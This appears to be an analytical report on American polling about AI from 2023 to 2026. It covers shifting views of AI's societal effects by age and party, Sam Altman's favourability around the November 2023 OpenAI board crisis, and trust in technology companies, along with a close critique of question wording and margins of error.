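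On "will be", the rise to January 2026 is seven points from the first March 2024 survey, which exceeds the margin of ±5.5. From the second, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the rise is five points, which is within the margin. Because the two surveys were only days apart, they can be averaged, which gives a rise of six points with a margin of ±4.7. Opinion therefore probably became more negative.

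The events of autumn 2023 had no visible effect on these answers. Views of AI's overall effects were almost the same in March 2024 as in June 2023, though a brief reaction could have come and gone in between. Larger changes came later. In late 2024, answers to both questions were at their most favourable and concern about extinction was at its lowest. Negative answers to the "will be" question then rose by 15 points in just over a year.

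Young adults account for much of that rise. In 2023 they were the age group most worried about extinction but also the most hopeful about AI's effect on society. Among those under 30, 45% thought AI's overall effects were positive, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. In March 2025, only 26% of adults under 30 expected the effects to be negative. That share was 56% in January 2026 and 44% in the spring, and both increases from March 2025 are larger than the margin of error of about ±10 points for a group of this size. Among people aged 65 and over, the share was 54% in March 2025 and 50% in January 2026.

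Democrats have also become more pessimistic. In the second March 2024 survey, 35% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. By January 2026, 48% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The change of president in January 2025 may partly explain this, since people tend to be more suspicious of a technology when the other party is in charge of regulating it, but none of these surveys tests that.

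## Trust: Sam Altman and the companies building AI

YouGov asked Americans about Sam Altman in its 18–20 November poll for the Economist, after OpenAI's board had dismissed him and before he returned. It found that 16% had a favourable opinion of him, 17% had an unfavourable one and 67% did not know. No other YouGov rating of Altman from that quarter has been found, so we cannot tell whether the crisis made him better known or less popular.

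Altman had the highest share of "don't know" answers of anyone in the poll's published favourability questions. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped to found OpenAI, was viewed favourably by 48% and unfavourably by 40%, while 12% did not know. For Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister whose government had just hosted the Bletchley Park summit, 61% did not know, a slightly lower share than for Altman.

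"Don't know" covers both people who had never heard of Altman and people who had heard of him but had no opinion. The toplines show only his name, not his job or company. A respondent who had read that the head of the company behind ChatGPT had lost his job might not have recognised the name "Sam Altman".

The third of respondents with an opinion were almost evenly split. The full sample had roughly the precision of 940 randomly chosen people, and a third of that is about 310, so the margin of error for the split is

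1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 310) ≈ 0.056,

or ±5.6 points. Among people with an opinion of Altman, the share who viewed him favourably was therefore 48%, but could plausibly have been anywhere from 43% to 54%. In the whole sample, his one-point deficit could have been a deficit of nearly five points or a lead of nearly three.

Strong opinions were less balanced, with 9% very unfavourable and 5% very favourable. That four-point gap is larger than its margin of error (±2.4). Some respondents may dislike technology bosses. Others may have assumed that a board would not dismiss a chief executive without good reason. They had little other information, since Fortune (2023) still called his exit "mostly unexplained" after he had returned.

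### What YouGov did not ask about OpenAI

The poll's published questions do not cover OpenAI's board, whether it was right to dismiss Altman, or whether people had heard about the dismissal. As in the early November round, AI was not among the issues respondents rated. The published question closest to technology policy was about China, which 35% called an immediate and serious technological threat.

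The next round, on 25–27 November, was the first after Altman's return. In the questions that The Economist/YouGov published, respondents rated Biden, Trump and congressional leaders but not Altman. The published questions also covered Gaza, Ukraine, the presidential race and Thanksgiving dinners, but not OpenAI or AI. YouGov did not report another 47 questions.

The only AI question found so far among YouGov's daily questions for 20–22 November is the one about human extinction. The questions before it in its set could have been about OpenAI.

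### AIPI's poll on the crisis

The AI Policy Institute did ask about the crisis, in a poll of 1,238 registered voters on 29–30 November, a week after Altman's return. It did not name the firm that conducted the fieldwork. It reported that 59% thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, while 13% thought it reduced the need.

AIPI's announcement paraphrases the question and links to separate toplines. It does not make clear whether respondents also read the word "chaos", or what else AIPI told them about the events. It also does not break down the other 28%, who presumably saw no effect or were unsure. It is hard to think of a reason why the crisis would reduce the need for regulation, so a sceptic would naturally have answered that it made no difference. Comparing 59% with 13% therefore probably makes opinion look more one-sided than it was.

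The poll does not show that the crisis persuaded anyone to support government action, although Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, said the saga had made the case for it "abundantly clear to Americans". In AIPI's October poll, 75% of registered voters already wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, so the 59% could consist almost entirely of people who held that view before the board dismissed Altman.

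### Opinions about an event few people had followed

In AIPI's poll, 72% took a side on what the crisis meant for regulation. Nine days earlier, only 33% of adult citizens gave YouGov an opinion of Altman. If that share had not changed, at least 39% of AIPI's respondents took a side without having an opinion of him. The comparison is rough, because AIPI polled registered voters, who tend to follow the news more closely, and some people will have learned about Altman in the meantime.

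One explanation is that many respondents formed an opinion on the spot about an event they barely knew about. Other questions in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–20 November suggest that people do this readily. YouGov first asked how much people had heard about a recent meeting between Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A third had heard nothing, and YouGov did not ask them whether the meeting had been a success. Many of the others were not sure, so only 42% of the sample gave a verdict.

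YouGov then told respondents that, according to Biden, Xi had agreed to crack down on companies making the chemicals used to produce fentanyl. 87% called this a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The results have no "not sure" category, so respondents had no easy way to decline, and nothing in the toplines suggests that YouGov skipped people who had heard nothing about the meeting. Those people apparently gave an opinion after reading one sentence of background.

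In a similar case, the AI Policy Institute described effective accelerationists to poll respondents as a group that wants to do everything possible to speed up AI. 65% then viewed them unfavourably and 13% favourably. Few voters had probably heard of this small online movement before, so their answers are better read as opinions about speeding up AI than about the movement.

The other explanation is that people can judge how a company should be governed without knowing who runs it. Someone who has never heard of Altman can still reasonably think that companies building powerful systems need outside supervision, and most Americans had at least heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) reports that 33% of the 11,201 adults surveyed that summer had heard or read a lot about AI, 56% a little and 10% nothing at all.

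This explanation fits AIPI's questions about liability in the same poll well, because they are questions of principle that people can answer without knowing anything about OpenAI. For example, 74% thought a company should be liable if someone used its model to create a new virus, and 68% if someone used it to create nude images of a person without consent.

It works less well for the question about the crisis, which was about whether a particular event had changed the need for regulation. AIPI may have told respondents enough to answer it. If a board dismisses its chief executive and has to take him back within days, even someone who has just learned of it has some evidence that the company cannot supervise itself. But the answer then depends heavily on AIPI's summary. The 59% is therefore better evidence that voters wanted AI regulated than that the OpenAI crisis had changed their minds.

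AIPI could have tested this by first asking respondents how much they had heard about the story, as YouGov did for the Biden–Xi meeting, and then separately reporting the answers of those who had followed it.

### Trust in technology executives and companies

Name recognition is the share of people who have heard of someone, favourability is whether they like him, and trust is whether they expect a person or company to do something specific, such as develop AI safely. People can distrust technology executives in general without being able to name one, or like an executive but not want him to set the rules for his own company.

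The YouGov evidence on trust comes from a poll of 1,001 voters it ran for AIPI in July 2023, four months before the crisis. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. If that was still true in November, at least 30% of Americans both liked Musk and distrusted technology executives to regulate AI, since the 48% who liked him and the 82% add up to 130%. This estimate ignores the difference between voters and adult citizens.

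The question was narrower than AIPI's summary. According to AI Impacts, respondents were given the statement that executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 82% agreed while 13% disagreed. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, so this negative wording probably overstates distrust. Respondents might also have agreed because they believe no industry should police itself, even if they think the executives are honest.

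When voters in the same poll were asked to choose after brief arguments, 57% preferred government regulation and 18% preferred self-regulation by the industry. So at least a quarter of voters distrusted executives to regulate themselves but did not choose government regulation.

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) called the result an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies", though a single poll cannot show erosion. AIPI repeated the statement in a survey of 1,053 people on 3 May, probably in 2024. Agreement was nine points lower, at 73%, and 12% were not sure. Disagreement was almost the same, at 14%, so there is no sign that more people had come to trust executives. The fall in agreement may be due to the "not sure" answer or to the different sample, as AIPI does not name YouGov as the firm behind this survey.

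Ipsos found similar distrust with a different question. Its *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reported that an overwhelming majority did not trust AI developers to act responsibly. But Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), from a poll on 24 July, found that more people trusted technology companies than distrusted them. The table compares these questions with one Ipsos asked in April, using AI Impacts' figures for the April and June polls.

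| Fieldwork | Pollster | Subject of the question | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ipsos | Companies developing AI carefully and with the public's well-being in mind | 23% (a great deal or somewhat) | 75% (a little or not at all) |
| June 2023 | Ipsos | Groups and companies developing AI responsibly | 15% | 83% |
| 18–21 July 2023 | YouGov, for AIPI | Executives regulating their own industry | 13% | 82% |
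| 24 July 2023 | Ipsos | Companies keeping their commitment to develop AI responsibly | 48% | 42% |
| 3 May, probably 2024 | AIPI, firm not named | Executives regulating their own industry | 14% | 73% |

Trust was 33 points higher in the late July poll than in Ipsos's June poll. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in about five weeks. In late July, Ipsos asked about companies that had just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and keeping a public promise demands less of a company than behaving responsibly in general. Ipsos also asked people to agree or disagree that they trusted the companies. Any tendency to agree with statements would have raised the trust figure, whereas in AIPI's poll it would have raised the distrust figure.

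Even people who trusted the companies often wanted rules. In the late July poll, 71% thought Congress should turn the voluntary commitments into legal requirements, so at least 19% both trusted the companies to keep their word and wanted a law requiring it. People who distrusted the companies did not necessarily trust the government either. In June, only 27% trusted the federal government to regulate AI, according to AI Impacts.

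### Altman's standing in 2026

Altman is better known now than in November 2023, but the increase is smaller than the headline figures suggest. In August 2026, YouGov's *Sam Altman* page gave his fame, the share who had heard of him, as 57%. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 adults surveyed in April 2026 were not familiar with him, implying that 69% were.

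| Measure | Positive | Negative | Neutral | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, 18–20 November 2023 | 16% | 17% | Not offered | 67% (don't know) |
| Verasight, 21–23 April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% (not familiar) |
| YouGov, page as of August 2026 | 16% | 26% | 15% | 43% (had not heard of him) |

The measures differ mainly in how they treat people without a clear opinion. In 2023, someone who had heard of Altman but had no view of him could only answer "don't know", while both 2026 measures count such people as neutral. Counting neutral respondents together with those who gave no rating makes the figures more comparable. Counted this way, the share with neither a positive nor a negative opinion fell from 67% in 2023 to 55% in Verasight's survey and 58% in YouGov's rating.

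The two 2026 measures also differ from each other. YouGov's rating, which YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* describes as quarterly, measures whether people have heard of Altman and whether they like him. Verasight asked for opinions of "technology executives" and listed him as "Sam Altman (OpenAI)". Naming his company probably helped some respondents place him, and may explain why fewer were unfamiliar with him. The firms also recruit their panels differently. Verasight finds some of its members through random samples of addresses and phone numbers.

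Despite these differences, the balance of opinion is almost the same in both. Among people with a positive or negative view, 39% were positive in Verasight's survey and 38% in YouGov's rating, compared with 48% in November 2023. Verasight's figure is nine or ten points lower than November's, which is more than its margin of error of about ±6.5. Altman's positive ratings have hardly changed since the week of his dismissal, while his negative ratings have risen by roughly ten points.
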